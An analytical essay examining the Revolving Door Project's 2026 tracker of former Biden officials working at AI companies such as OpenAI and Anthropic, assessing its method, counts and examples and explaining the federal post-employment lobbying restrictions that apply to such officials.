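# The Revolving Door Project's analysis of AI industry hiring of former Biden officials

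## The Revolving Door Project and its August 2026 analysis

On 3 August 2026 the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group in Washington, published *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*, a list of 98 people who held senior posts under President Joe Biden and later went to work in the AI industry. A week later the group put the number at over 100. In a newsletter article on 12 August, *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, Aya Dardari, one of the list's three authors, argued that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic gain influence over regulation and government contracts by hiring these people, and that a future Democratic administration should therefore keep them out of high-level posts, "especially in AI policy or procurement-focused roles".

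"Revolving door" is the usual American term for the movement of people between government posts and jobs in the industries that government regulates or buys from. The way the US staffs its government encourages this movement. Each new administration chooses about 4,000 political appointees, who normally leave when it ends, while career civil servants fill nearly all other federal jobs and stay on under the next president. So when Donald Trump replaced Biden in January 2025, Biden's appointees all needed new work at the same time, and many could hope to return under the next Democratic president.

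The tracker also covers some career officials. The Revolving Door Project concedes that some of them may have planned to stay in government and lost their jobs in the Trump administration's attacks on the civil service. But it argues that the private sector has plenty of jobs outside AI and government relations, and that it is "revealing" when former officials choose to help AI companies "shore up their political power".

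The underlying worry is regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. This can happen without bribery. An official who hopes for a job at a company may go easy on it while still in office. A company that employs former officials may be better at influencing current ones. An official who comes from a company may continue to see things its way. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others, which matters for Dardari's argument.

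### The group and its earlier campaigns

Jeff Hauser founded the Revolving Door Project in 2015 at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank, and still runs it. According to The Forward's December 2020 profile, *Meet Jeff Hauser, the Jewish gadfly pushing Biden to the left*, the group's original purpose was to press Hillary Clinton to make progressive appointments after her widely expected election victory. When she lost, the group turned to pressing Democrats in Congress. Hauser began his career as an antitrust lawyer in George W. Bush's Justice Department, where, by the group's own account, his frustration taught him how much power the executive branch holds. He later worked for the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American labor unions, and for the progressive campaign group MoveOn. He had a staff of eight in 2020. The group's staff list from early 2026 has twelve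 names, including his, plus five fellows.

The group operates under a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that takes in donations on its behalf. The think tank was its first sponsor, and the current one is the Goodnation Foundation, a New York charity that sponsors many projects. The Hewlett Foundation's grant record *Center for Economic and Policy Research* lists $100,000 for the group in November 2021, and the foundation gave the same amount again in September 2022. Grantable's grant database entry *Goodnation Foundation Inc* lists $34,998 from the Demand Progress Education Fund, a progressive advocacy group, in 2023. The Democracy Fund has funded work on executive branch reform and the civil service. Sums like these would not cover eight people's salaries, so other donors must supply a good part of the budget.

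Its politics are openly on the left of the Democratic Party. On its *About Us* page, the group calls for a "corporate crackdown", a government-wide effort against corporate wrongdoing, and wants dedicated civil servants in place of people who rotate between short stints in government and longer ones in the industries they are supposed to regulate. It also uses "revolving door" more broadly than most people do. The Forward noted that the phrase usually refers to lobbyists going in and out of government, whereas Hauser objects to appointees who have worked for or led certain corporations, whether or not they ever lobbied. He doesn't think such people are bad, but he thinks they have a conflict of interest, because few people want to crack down on a place where they used to work. "You lose the distance," he told the paper.

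Many of the group's targets have been Democrats. In April 2020 the Revolving Door Project and the Demand Progress Education Fund demanded that House Democratic leaders seek the resignation of Donna Shalala, a House Democrat, from the commission overseeing bailout money. After Biden's election the project opposed his choice of Jeff Zients to coordinate the COVID-19 response, citing Zients's alleged closeness to the health care industry. This opposition drew criticism from the center. The Washington Post's editorial board could not see "what's wrong with pursuing worthy objectives in the most cost-effective manner". An anonymous Democratic operative complained to Politico that while others were organizing to beat Trump, Hauser had been doing opposition research on potential Democratic appointees. Politico called Hauser "the thorn in the Biden transition's side", and the left-wing magazine CounterPunch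 (2021) repeated the label with approval.

In August 2024 the Revolving Door Project ran a series called "The Corporate Revolvers Who Hurt the Biden Admin". It argued that appointees with extensive ties to big business had damaged Biden's agenda and that Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for president, should not repeat the mistake. The newsletter's conclusion two years later is nearly the same, with the AI industry added. The group already held this view, and the tracker provided new examples. That doesn't make the view wrong, but the group didn't derive its recommendation from the tracker's counts.

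The Revolving Door Project had also criticized Democratic leaders over AI for months. In December 2025 it faulted them in The American Prospect (2025), a partner magazine, for showing little interest in the regulation that Democratic voters wanted. In January 2026 it joined other advocacy groups in a letter to Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, objecting that the leaders of his new commission on AI policy had deep ties to Big Tech (Axios, *Inside Democrats' AI division*). In September 2026, after OpenAI hired the daughter of Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate, *What OpenAI Having Chuck Schumer's Daughter as a Lobbyist Tells Us* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) presented the hire as another case of powerful families, regardless of party, entangled with the companies that people are organizing against.

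The Revolving Door Project also keeps a list of people it holds responsible for the Trump administration's AI policy. Fletcher Calcagno launched it on 9 July 2026 with *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker*. The list includes David Sacks, Trump's former AI and crypto czar; the investor Marc Andreessen; and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, is listed for his work on the current administration, though Common Dreams pointed out that he once served in Bill Clinton's. The group has also listed Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI and whom it calls the primary author of Trump's AI Action Plan. OpenAI, which has hired the most Biden officials, therefore recruits from the Republican side as well. Another list covers people who influence Democrats on AI. *Elites Influencing Democrats on AI Policy* includes an entry by Clarke (2026) on Jay Carney, who was Barack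 Obama's press secretary, then a senior executive at Amazon, and is now a partner at the investment firm SV Angel.

The "villains" profiles describe what each person did to shape policy. The tracker of Biden officials requires only that a person held a senior government job and then took a job in the AI industry.

### The newsletter's argument

Stripped of its examples, Dardari's case runs roughly as follows:

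1. AI companies have hired many former senior Biden officials, OpenAI most of all, with 22.
2. These people bring knowledge of government, and contacts in it, that their employers can use.
3. The companies want light regulation, including preemption (the overriding of state AI laws by federal law), and they want government contracts.
4. What the companies want conflicts with what is good for the public.
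5. So a future Democratic administration should keep these people out of its senior ranks, above all in jobs that deal with AI policy or purchasing.

Dardari spends most of the article on what the companies want and the harm they allegedly do: lobbying, campaign money, lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, and the software company Palantir's work for immigration enforcement. Dardari describes the hires themselves mostly by their old and new job titles, and is cautious about what they achieve. Former defense officials "could" give OpenAI an advantage in contracting, and Palantir is "likely" eager to keep its government business under a Democratic president. Dardari does not identify a rule that a former official softened or a contract that one brought in.

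The argument also has a gap just before the conclusion. The title refers to what companies gain by employing former officials now, but the recommendation is about what would happen if those people later returned to government. A reader could accept the account of what companies gain and still doubt the recommendation, since a person may serve an employer loyally and then serve the public loyally after changing jobs. Hauser's remark about losing the distance would fill the gap if it's true, but Dardari takes the point for granted.

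Dardari argues partly from public opinion, citing polls in which most Americans oppose data centers in their communities and want strong regulation of AI, and concludes that Democrats have to choose between the industry and the public. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia families sue Meta, accuse its data center of tainting their water* (2026) reports similar opposition in Georgia, citing an April poll of likely primary voters in which nearly 53% of Republicans and more than 75% of Democrats disapproved of a data center in their community. A party might decline to appoint former AI company staff for electoral reasons alone, without believing that any of them would do the job badly.

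### Newton County

The newsletter opens in Newton County, Georgia, east of Atlanta, where Meta broke ground on a $750 million data center in 2018. Dardari writes that the finished center uses roughly 500,000 gallons of water a day, around 10% of the county's use. Residents have had dry wells, sediment in their groundwater and soaring electricity prices. "I can't drink the water," says Beverly Morris, who lives next door to the center. The county expects a water deficit by 2030.

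Most of these details appear in Eli Tan's 2025 New York Times article, *Their water taps ran dry when Meta built next door*, though some are less certain there. The article gives 500,000 gallons a day as typical for a data center like Meta's, not as Meta's measured use. The 10% figure is better sourced, since it comes from Mike Hopkins, who runs the county's water and sewerage authority. But in May, the Atlanta station WSB-TV (2026) reported about 102,000 gallons a day, or 2% of the county's use, without saying where it got the numbers. Both pairs of figures imply a county total of about five million gallons a day, but they differ by a factor of five on Meta's share.

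Tan attributes the 2030 deficit to a report from 2024. Newton County's *One Water Resources Analysis* (2024) lists a "potential water supply deficit in 2035" in its planning timeline and cautions against making policy on its projections alone. Either way, Meta's existing center would be a small part of the cause. Hopkins told Tan that nine more companies had applied to build data centers in the county, some asking for as much as six million gallons a day, more than the whole county uses.

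The well problems are a separate issue, though the newsletter combines the two. Meta says that all the water for building and running the center comes from a local utility. Morris told the BBC in *'I can't drink the water'* that construction disturbed her private well and filled it with sediment. Meta disputes this, citing a groundwater study it commissioned that found no adverse effect. Dardari omits Meta's denial. The local development authority, which manages the site, told Tan that the cause was unknown. It had done no well study before construction, so there is no baseline for comparison. Three neighbors also told Tan or his paper that they had had well problems since the center was built. WSB-TV found one resident who couldn't say whether Meta was to blame for his muddy water and another whose well was fine. In September 2026, the Morrises and three other families sued Meta and the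 development authority. Meta told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that groundwater flows away from the families' properties and that it would defend itself against "baseless lawsuits".

The harm to the wells is plausible but unproven, and it has no bearing on hiring. Meta started building more than two years before Biden took office, and the site's key tax incentives came from the local development authority, not from any federal agency. Dardari doesn't connect any of the nine former Biden officials at Meta with the site. Even if the families win on every count, they will have shown that Meta damaged its neighbors' wells, not what Meta gets from its former officials.

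That question needs other evidence. Employment records can show how many officials the companies hired and how senior they were. The law bars former officials from some contacts with former colleagues for a time, but allows them to help an employer in other ways. Lobbying filings and campaign finance reports can show what the companies ask of government, but not whether a former official helped them get it. Finding that out requires examining particular contracts and disputes, along with statistical studies that compare employers with and without such hires. Whether the companies' wishes conflict with the public interest is partly a factual question, as in Newton County, and partly a political judgment that data can't settle. Whether to follow the recommendation to keep former industry employees out of government depends on how they behave once they are back in office, and on what a government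 loses by doing without them.

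## The tracker of former Biden officials at AI companies

Dardari's first premise, that AI companies have hired many former senior Biden officials, is based on the tracker. Dardari compiled it with Hannah Story Brown and Andrea Beaty. They explain their method in a few lines above the list of names.

The Revolving Door Project began with targeted searches for people who worked in the executive branch under Biden and now work for an AI company or sit on its board. It judged whether each person's government job was senior from their title and duties, and checked work histories against professional biographies and government records. It included employers that "significantly hinge on AI" and left out those that merely use AI products.

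The Revolving Door Project lists nine kinds of organization that can pass this test. Five are close to the technology: developers of AI products such as chatbots, developers of AI for defense, makers of AI hardware, AI startups, and "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest data centers. The other four are industry and lobbying groups, investment firms that prominently back AI startups, holding companies with a prominent AI focus, and consulting firms focused on AI, a category that includes firms with clients in the AI industry.

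The Revolving Door Project searches AI companies for former officials, so its list leaves out officials who went elsewhere. It also leaves out anyone who joined one of these companies and then left, because the group counts only people who work there now. The group sets no fixed threshold for seniority, such as a pay grade or Senate confirmation. It includes Jared Lang of Palantir, who was most recently a policy adviser in an office of the Department of Homeland Security, though another researcher might have left him off.

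The searches have probably missed some people, since not everyone at an AI company has a public profile. The group hopes to find more through other sources, including requests for government records under the Freedom of Information Act. Its count is therefore best read as a minimum under its own definitions, though it would be too high under a stricter definition of "senior" or "AI industry".

### The counts

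Between 3 and 10 August, the tracker's count rose from 98 to over 100, and the Revolving Door Project widened one category by adding "and investment firms" to "venture capital firms" that prominently invest in AI startups. The increase could have come from new names, the wider definition, or both. The group updated the tracker again on 16 September, but its index of publications still gives the number as "over 100", so it does not show whether the count has grown since August.

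Dardari counts 22 former Biden officials at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, nine at Meta and three at Palantir. These 48 people are a little under half of the just over 100 on the list. Since Meta ranks third, no other employer can have more than nine, so the remaining 50-plus people must work for at least six others, and probably many more. Amazon is one, though Dardari gives no number for it.

OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than a third of the list, though they have far fewer employees than Meta or Amazon, so company size can't explain their share. A more likely explanation is that both companies were building up their work with government almost from nothing in these years, while the older technology companies had long had people in Washington. (Jay Carney, who used to work at Amazon, would never appear on the tracker because he left government long before Biden took office.) This doesn't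 contradict Dardari, since a company may well open a Washington operation to influence Washington. If it is right, though, hiring should slow once the new offices are fully staffed. Readers could test that against later versions of the tracker if the group published exact counts.

Dardari reports that OpenAI hired former Biden officials from the Commerce, Defense, Justice and Treasury departments and the White House, while Anthropic hired from Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security, State and the White House. Meta's nine hires all came from the State Department or the White House. The group warns that its totals by workplace may exceed the number of people because some held posts in several agencies.

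An official who goes easy on a company in the hope of a job there would normally work at an agency with power over it. Diplomats had little power over Meta, and none of the nine is described as coming from the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission, the two agencies that enforce federal competition law. White House staff are harder to rule out because they can influence almost anything. Still, the list gives little support to the worry that officials went easy on Meta in the hope of a job, and more to the idea that Meta wanted people who know how government works.

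### The people whom Dardari names

Dardari names 13 of the 48 people at the four companies. The newsletter doesn't include the dates when any of them left government or joined a company. Hiring dates for the four at OpenAI come from *How OpenAI Hacked The Military-Industrial Complex*, Henry Burke's 2026 article for the investigative news site The Lever. The source for Tarun Chhabra is *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*, a 2025 gossip item in The Daily Beast that describes him as "recently" hired by Anthropic. In the table, a dash marks a date or job that the newsletter leaves out.

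| Person | Posts under Biden | Joined | Job at the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI | Principal deputy assistant secretary of defense for special operations; then chief of staff to the Army Secretary | February 2024 | Leads national security at OpenAI for Government |
| Sasha Baker, OpenAI | National Security Council; then deputy and acting under secretary of defense for policy | August 2024 | Head of national security policy |
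| Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI | CHIPS Program Office, Commerce Department | August 2024 | Data centers and infrastructure |
| Benjamin Schwartz, OpenAI | Head of the national security division, CHIPS Program Office | August 2024 | Data centers and infrastructure |
| Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic | Coordinator for technology and national security, National Security Council | 2025 | – |
| Joel Meyer, Anthropic | Several senior posts, Department of Homeland Security | – | Heads work with federal civilian agencies |
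| Benjamin Della Rocca, Anthropic | National Security Council staff | – | – |
| Kristine Lee, Anthropic | National Security Council staff | – | – |
| Molly Montgomery, Meta | Deputy assistant secretary for Europe and Eurasia, State Department | – | Director of public policy |
| Alicia Romano, Meta | State Department; National Security Council | – | Manages public policy work |
| Steven Schram, Meta | Several State Department posts | – | Manages the Child Safety Project |
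| Thomas Puppi, Palantir | Director for cyber plans and operations, Defense Department | – | Senior counselor |
| Jared Lang, Palantir | Policy adviser, Department of Homeland Security | – | Deployment strategist |

Dardari gives only the first of Mulligan's two posts. According to the Aspen Security Forum's speaker biography, *Katrina Mulligan*, her last government job was chief of staff to Christine Wormuth, Biden's Army Secretary. The omission makes her sound more like a special operations expert and less like someone who ran the Army Secretary's office. It also matters because the legal limits on former officials depend partly on the office they have just left.

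Sasha Baker was still acting under secretary of defense for policy in mid-September 2023, when she spoke at a press conference in Seoul, and she was at OpenAI less than a year later. Perry World House's *Sasha Baker*, a biography from a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, also lists her as a visiting fellow for the 2024–25 academic year. If former officials are sorted by destination, she could correctly be classified under either universities or AI.

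Both women had worked for Democrats for years. Baker was deputy chief of staff to Ashton Carter, Obama's last defense secretary, and national security adviser to Senator Elizabeth Warren, a leading critic of the revolving door. She then joined Biden's National Security Council in 2021. Mulligan was the first person Obama hired for his Senate campaign, and her first task was to buy the web address barackobama.com. She later served on his National Security Council staff. According to *Katrina Mulligan*, a biography from the California conference center Sunnylands, she was also once acting head of national security at the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party.

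These careers support one of the Revolving Door Project's assumptions, that the people on its list are "likely to be in positions of power for a future Democratic administration". Baker and Mulligan worked for one Democratic president and came back for the next. Between administrations, such people have traditionally worked in places like a senator's office or a party-aligned think tank. AI companies are a newer destination, and the group is worried because these companies have their own stake in federal decisions.

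### Hired while Biden was president

All four people Dardari names at OpenAI joined while Biden was still in office. The Washington Times (2025) also dates Mulligan's move to 2024. Biden was running for re-election when OpenAI hired her in February of that year. By the end of August, Kamala Harris had replaced him as the candidate, and nobody knew who would win. So the usual explanation for a wave of departures, that a change of president puts every appointee out of work at once, doesn't apply to these four.

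This helps the group's case in one way, because the four joined OpenAI while people they had worked with were still running the agencies, not after losing their posts to Trump. Any value their contacts had was greatest then, though federal law restricted some uses of them for a time.

It also weakens the case in another way. The tracker presents the hires as AI companies "hedging their bets on Democratic leaders" while Trump and the industry are close. But OpenAI hired Mulligan in February 2024, before Trump returned to office, so that hire can't have been such a hedge. OpenAI was hiring from the party then in power, which is more ordinary for a company. Most of the political appointees the four knew in government left in January 2025. Since then, the four's knowledge of how agencies work and their contacts among career staff have kept more of their value than their friendships with other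 Biden appointees, though that could change when Democrats return to power.

The available dates for Anthropic's hires look different. Elizabeth Kelly, a former special assistant to the president at the National Economic Council, joined in March 2025. Benjamin Merkel was Biden's liaison to the Senate until January 2025 and was a legislative analyst at Anthropic by mid-2025. Chhabra's hiring was also recent news around then. These moves do fit the ordinary pattern of appointees looking for work after their president leaves office, and they are easier to read as a bet on the next Democratic administration.

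Former Biden staff may also have joined Anthropic because they liked its politics. The Daily Beast jokingly called Anthropic the Democrats' "own AI company", pointing to Democratic donors among its backers and board members and to its opposition to Trump's main budget bill. The company might still have wanted them for their contacts, so both explanations can be true, and the dates alone can't distinguish between them.

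### Policy, sales and other work

Former officials could help a company with either regulation or contracts, but generally in different jobs. Policy staff argue the company's case to officials and legislators. Sales staff (companies tend to say "partnerships") find government customers and negotiate agreements with them. Three of the 13 people plainly have policy jobs: Sasha Baker at OpenAI, and Montgomery and Romano at Meta.

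Baker's work gives some idea of what such a job involves. In April 2026 she spoke at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American leadership in AI. Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026) reports that she said the government would have to educate a generation of analysts, soldiers and diplomats to keep applying human judgment when they use AI. She also described her effort to bring OpenAI's engineers to Congress, the White House and the Pentagon to explain the technology to policymakers. A supporter of the company would call this education, but a critic could fairly reply that officials who learn about AI from OpenAI's engineers are likely to learn OpenAI's view of it, even if everything the engineers say is true.

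Mulligan and Meyer work on the sales side. Burke quotes a description of Mulligan's role as structuring agreements with the Defense Department and other national security customers. In June 2025 she told a Washington audience that she was working on four projects, involving the national laboratories, the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the industrial base. "We have to partner with government," she said, as part of developing AI safely and responsibly. Meyer, who according to the newsletter set up the first AI task force at Homeland Security, now heads Anthropic's business with civilian agencies. Lang's title at Palantir, deployment strategist, suggests helping customers put the company's software to use, which is close to sales.

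Two more of the 13, Dwyer and Schwartz, came from the office that ran the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes computer chip manufacturing in the United States. Dwyer directed the building of the office's $39 billion investment portfolio and sat on its investment committee. OpenAI hired both to help develop data centers and other infrastructure. Their experience with large, partly public construction projects is useful for that work even if they never talk to a former colleague. Burke presents them mainly as part of OpenAI's move into defense, and notes that Dwyer had been the senior aide to the Pentagon's head of research and technology, while Schwartz had advised on terrorism and South Asia under Obama. Both have a defense background, but the OpenAI jobs he describes are not defense jobs.

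That leaves five people. Schram manages a child safety project at Meta, which could involve improving the product, dealing with legislators who want to regulate it, or both. Puppi's title, senior counselor, could cover many kinds of work. Dardari lists former posts for Chhabra, Della Rocca and Lee, but not current ones.

Job titles are only a rough guide to what these people do. Mulligan's titles have included director of national security partnerships, according to ClearanceJobs, and head of federal partnerships, and her Sunnylands biography describes her as leading both policy and partnerships. The company's biggest questions about the military are also policy questions, so selling to the government and persuading it on policy may not be clearly separate jobs.

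Some of the people Dardari leaves out would have illustrated the argument better. Merkel spent a year presenting the White House's case to the Senate, then went to work on legislation for Anthropic. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, became an adviser to the company, and few people could know more about that administration's AI policy. Kelly, by contrast, became head of beneficial deployments, which doesn't sound like a government relations job.

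### The Lever's account of OpenAI's hiring

Burke's article is the fullest account of how OpenAI came to employ so many people from the national security world. It begins in January 2024, when the company removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses of its models from its usage policies. OpenAI first said the change was meant to make the rules clearer, but when pressed, a spokesman acknowledged that the company wanted to pursue national security uses. The company hired Mulligan the next month. In June, Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command until that year, joined the board. OpenAI hired the three other Biden officials in August.

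The sequence is good evidence that OpenAI hired these people as part of a plan to work with the military, but weaker evidence of exactly what it wanted from them. A business entering the defense market needs employees who understand classified work and military purchasing, and nearly everyone who understands those things learned them in government. It also benefits from employees with government contacts. Burke favors contacts as the explanation and quotes the journalist Seth Harp, who was describing an opportunity rather than something Mulligan had done. Harp said that Mulligan's special operations connections could help OpenAI win money from the military's classified budget, and that "there's lots of money to be made in that."

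Burke describes 14 people whom OpenAI brought in between early 2024 and some time after the summer of 2025. At least eight had served in the executive branch under Biden, and others came from Congress. In 2024, the company hired Matt Rimkunas, who leads its federal affairs team, and Meghan Dorn. Both are former aides to the Republican senator Lindsey Graham, and they are the only two of the 14 whom Burke identifies as registered to lobby for OpenAI. Laphonza Butler, a former Democratic senator, became an adviser to the company in 2025.

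Burke attributes the most concrete result to Joseph Larson, crediting him with directing the deal that OpenAI reached with the Pentagon in early 2026. OpenAI made Larson its head of government in July 2025. He had been a deputy chief digital and AI officer at the Pentagon and then an executive at Anduril, a maker of military technology. Larson does not appear in the newsletter.

This article is not independent support for the tracker. The two sources are closely connected, since the Revolving Door Project described Burke as one of its senior researchers in June 2025. The socialist magazine Jacobin also ran the article, as *OpenAI Is Bleeding Cash. Its Solution?*, but that does not make it a second source. Jacobin's subheading described the hires as "over a dozen former defense bureaucrats", although by Burke's own descriptions only nine of the 14, including General Nakasone, had worked in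 the Defense Department. This casts little doubt on the hiring dates, which are easy to check and which OpenAI would have good reason to correct. But the claim that the company was turning to "a reliable tool of corporate influence" is the group's own interpretation, published elsewhere.

### What a count of 100 can support

The tracker doesn't include the total number of senior Biden officials or where the rest of them went, so it can't show whether 100 is a lot. As a rough comparison, 100 people would be 2.5% of the approximately 4,000 political appointments that each administration makes. The true share of senior officials who went into AI could be higher, because many of those posts are junior, or lower, because more than one person held many of the posts over four years and the tracker also includes career officials. The share would be 10% if 1,000 people met the group's standard for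 seniority and 2% if 5,000 did.

The number of former officials who went elsewhere matters just as much. Former officials have always gone to law firms, banks, consultancies, defense contractors, universities and think tanks. If 400 of Biden's senior people went to law firms and 100 to AI companies, AI would be one more employer of Washington professionals. The tracker is consistent with that, but also with more of them going to AI than anywhere else, which would be unusual.

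The tracker also doesn't compare Biden's officials with those of earlier administrations. A strict comparison would be hard, because OpenAI was barely a year old when Obama's officials left in January 2017, and Anthropic didn't exist. But the group could count how many Obama officials went to Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the first 18 months or so after leaving, and compare that with the same figure for Biden's. If the numbers were similar, the tracker would mostly be documenting a long-standing practice in the technology industry, with some new companies added. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether the hires reflect the industry's growth or a greater interest in hiring former officials.

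A list that covers only one party's officials also can't show whether companies favor that party. OpenAI employs the former chief of staff to Biden's Army Secretary, but its hires also include Graham's former aides and, since November 2026, Dan Driscoll, Trump's former Army Secretary, who advises on national security. This pattern fits the group's claim that companies are hedging their bets quite well, but the evidence for hedging comes from hires on both sides, and the tracker lists only former Biden officials.

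A different problem is that the definition is broad, and the further the list extends beyond companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, the less readers can learn about AI policy from a name on it. Dardari's survey of the wider industry includes Apple, Oracle, the five biggest defense contractors, the consulting firm CACI International, and RAISE US, a job-retraining nonprofit that Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, helps to lead. Many of these would exist in much the same form without AI. The test also applies to the employer, not the job, so someone who left the State Department to handle European social media policy at Meta would count as having joined the AI industry, as would someone who went to Amazon to work on warehouse regulation.

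The newsletter also has a few slips. Dardari lists three Biden hires in the heading for Palantir, but writes below it that the company has brought in two former Biden officials "with experience in national security" and names Puppi and Lang. The third may have a different background, or one of the numbers may be wrong. Dardari also misspells Dwyer's name as "Dywer". These slips don't affect the main finding of the article, which was written to a weekly deadline, and the group asks readers to send corrections.

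A bare count is weak evidence that the AI industry has an unusual hold on former Democratic officials, but the list doesn't need the missing comparisons to be useful to people staffing a future Democratic administration. When they decide whether to appoint a particular former official, they need accurate information about where that person has worked since and what the job was. Whether 2% or 20% of the person's old colleagues did the same makes no difference to that decision. For these readers, the difference between Baker's policy work and Dwyer's work on data centers is more useful than any total.

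The Revolving Door Project says some career officials may have been pushed out of government in 2025 by the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting effort that Elon Musk led, and by the campaign against the civil service led by Trump's budget director, Russell Vought. It argues that these officials could still have worked elsewhere.

James Baker's career tests that answer. He ran the Office of Net Assessment, often called the Pentagon's think tank, from 2015 until the Trump administration temporarily closed it in 2025. Defense One's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that he joined the company in May 2026 as "strategist-in-residence", to lead analysis of how AI is affecting American institutions and competition with China. He meets the tracker's criteria because he was a senior official under Biden and now works for an AI company. But he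 had held the same post under Obama and in Trump's first term, he lost it when the office closed, and his new job sounds much like his old one. Nakasone also meets the criteria, although he took up his two commands in 2018, under Trump. Neither man is an obvious candidate for a political post under the next Democratic president. Anthropic may still gain standing in Washington from employing James Baker, and the group would presumably say so, but that standing would come from a reputation he built under three presidents and has little to do with Biden or the Democrats.

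## What the law lets former officials do for an employer

Federal law places few limits on where former officials may work. The main statute is section 207 of the federal criminal code, which dates from 1962. None of its seven restrictions stops anyone from taking a job, according to an official summary, *18 U.S.C. § 207*. The statute mostly restricts calls, letters and meetings in which a former official tries to influence the government for an employer. Former officials can usually advise the employer legally. In its newsletter, the Revolving Door Project doesn't discuss these rules or accuse anyone of breaking them.

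### Contracts, cases and general policy

Under the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*, former officials of any rank who worked "personally and substantially" on a contract, grant, investigation or lawsuit may not contact a federal agency or court about it on anyone else's behalf with the intent to influence. The ban lasts as long as the matter does. Its aim, according to an ethics guide from the Department of the Interior, is to prevent people from "switching sides".

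Supervisors are also barred for two years from lobbying on matters that were pending under their authority during their last year in office, even if they took no part in them. For example, an assistant secretary whose staff handled a grant can't lobby for the recipient on that grant until the two years are up.

Both bars apply only to a "particular matter involving specific parties", the legal term for a matter with named parties. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Permanent restriction on any former employee's representations to United States* gives examples of work this excludes. A mine safety official who helped to write new health standards may later argue about them for a mining company, because the standards apply to the whole industry. A rule that a Food and Drug Administration employee drafts for a medical device is still general policy even if only three or four companies make the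 device, since others could enter the market. But if the mine safety official also helped to defend the standards against a trade association's lawsuit, the permanent bar applies to that lawsuit because it has named parties.

By the same reasoning, someone who drafted a federal reporting rule for developers of the largest AI models could later argue about that rule on behalf of one of those developers, even if the rule covered only five companies because of their size. The two bars matter a lot to former contracting officers and prosecutors, but rarely to people who worked on AI policy in government.

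### Cooling-off periods

The cooling-off periods do cover general policy. For one year, a former senior official may not ask their old agency for official action on any subject, even one they never worked on there. The statute defines "senior" mainly by pay. USDA's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Post-Employment Restrictions* (2026) gives the current threshold as $197,220. The Revolving Door Project judged seniority by title and duties, so its tracker may include people who earned too little to have a cooling-off period.

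The "old agency" can also be just one part of a department. The government's list of separate components, reproduced by FindLaw, divides the Commerce Department into 11 parts, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls. A senior official who served only at NIST can call the export control bureau the day after leaving. The Army also counts separately from the rest of the Defense Department, which matters for Katrina Mulligan, whose last post was in the Army Secretary's office. But the division does not apply to officials on the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top political posts, and the statute forbids dividing the Executive Office of the President, which includes the National Security Council.

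For two years after leaving office, cabinet secretaries and the most senior White House staff may not lobby their old agency or anyone in the top executive branch posts listed by law. In 2007, Congress lengthened this cooling-off period from one year to two. For Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, it runs until January 2027. The regulations still allow some contact during that period. In one example they give, a former White House budget director now runs a computer company and wants the new administration to change its policy on computer chips. The former director may raise this with a fairly senior Commerce employee whose post is not on the list.

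### Behind-the-scenes help and Congress

The regulations explicitly allow a former official to help an employer behind the scenes, by giving advice without contacting officials in person. In one example, a government employee administers a research contract with "Q Company" and then goes to work for the company. A vice president asks her to write a paper on whom to contact at her old agency and what to tell them, so that the company can win more funding and settle a dispute over the contract. Under the regulations, she "may do so."

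The help must stay behind the scenes. A report that a former official writes for a client to submit counts as a communication if the official intends the agency to know who wrote it. Sitting silently in a meeting can count as an attempt to influence the agency, and so can discussing a case with an old boss at a cocktail party. Section 207 bars advice itself only in narrow cases, chiefly certain trade and treaty negotiations and work for foreign governments.

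These restrictions on former executive officials don't cover lobbying Congress for a company. In another example from the regulations, a Federal Trade Commission employee who helped decide to bring a case against a company may later join that company and lobby members of Congress about the case. Section 207 therefore left Benjamin Merkel, who was Biden's liaison to the Senate, free to contact senators for Anthropic from his first day. Former officials may also publish opinion articles and speak at large conferences, even with some current officials in the audience. An exception for purely scientific or technological information, given under procedures that the agency accepts, could help an AI company explain a technical product.

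A company can legally get much of what Dardari thinks it wants from a former official: knowledge of how an agency makes decisions, who makes them, and which arguments work. The law is more effective at stopping the former official from contacting the agency on the company's behalf.

### Defense officials and large contracts

Former officials can generally help an employer behind the scenes, but senior defense officials are the main exception. Section 1045 of a defense law that took effect in December 2017 temporarily bans them from "lobbying activities" concerning the Defense Department after they leave it. The ban lasts two years for lieutenant generals, vice admirals, officers above them and civilians of equivalent grade, according to the legal alert *Strict New DOD Revolving Door Prohibitions Effective Now*. It lasts one year for brigadier and major generals, their naval counterparts and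 equivalent civilians. Someone leaving a post like Sasha Baker's, acting under secretary of defense for policy, would probably fall under the two-year ban.

"Lobbying activities" here includes research and planning meant for use in contacting officials. A recently retired general who wrote a paper like the one for Q Company to help lobby the Pentagon would probably be breaking the law. The watchdog group POGO welcomed this part of the law in *Defense Lobbying Ban Might Drain Pentagon Swamp*. The law firm Holland & Knight (2018) notes that the ban also covers approaches to other executive agencies about defense business, but not approaches to Congress. The same general could therefore help an AI company ask Congress for a larger Pentagon AI budget.

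Under a separate rule, the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on former official's acceptance of compensation from contractor*, an official who held a key role in choosing the winner of a contract worth more than $10 million may not take pay from that contractor for one year. These roles include the contracting officer and the members of the board that evaluates bids. The rule covers a small number of purchasing staff, and it would not stop a policy official from joining a company whose software their department had bought.

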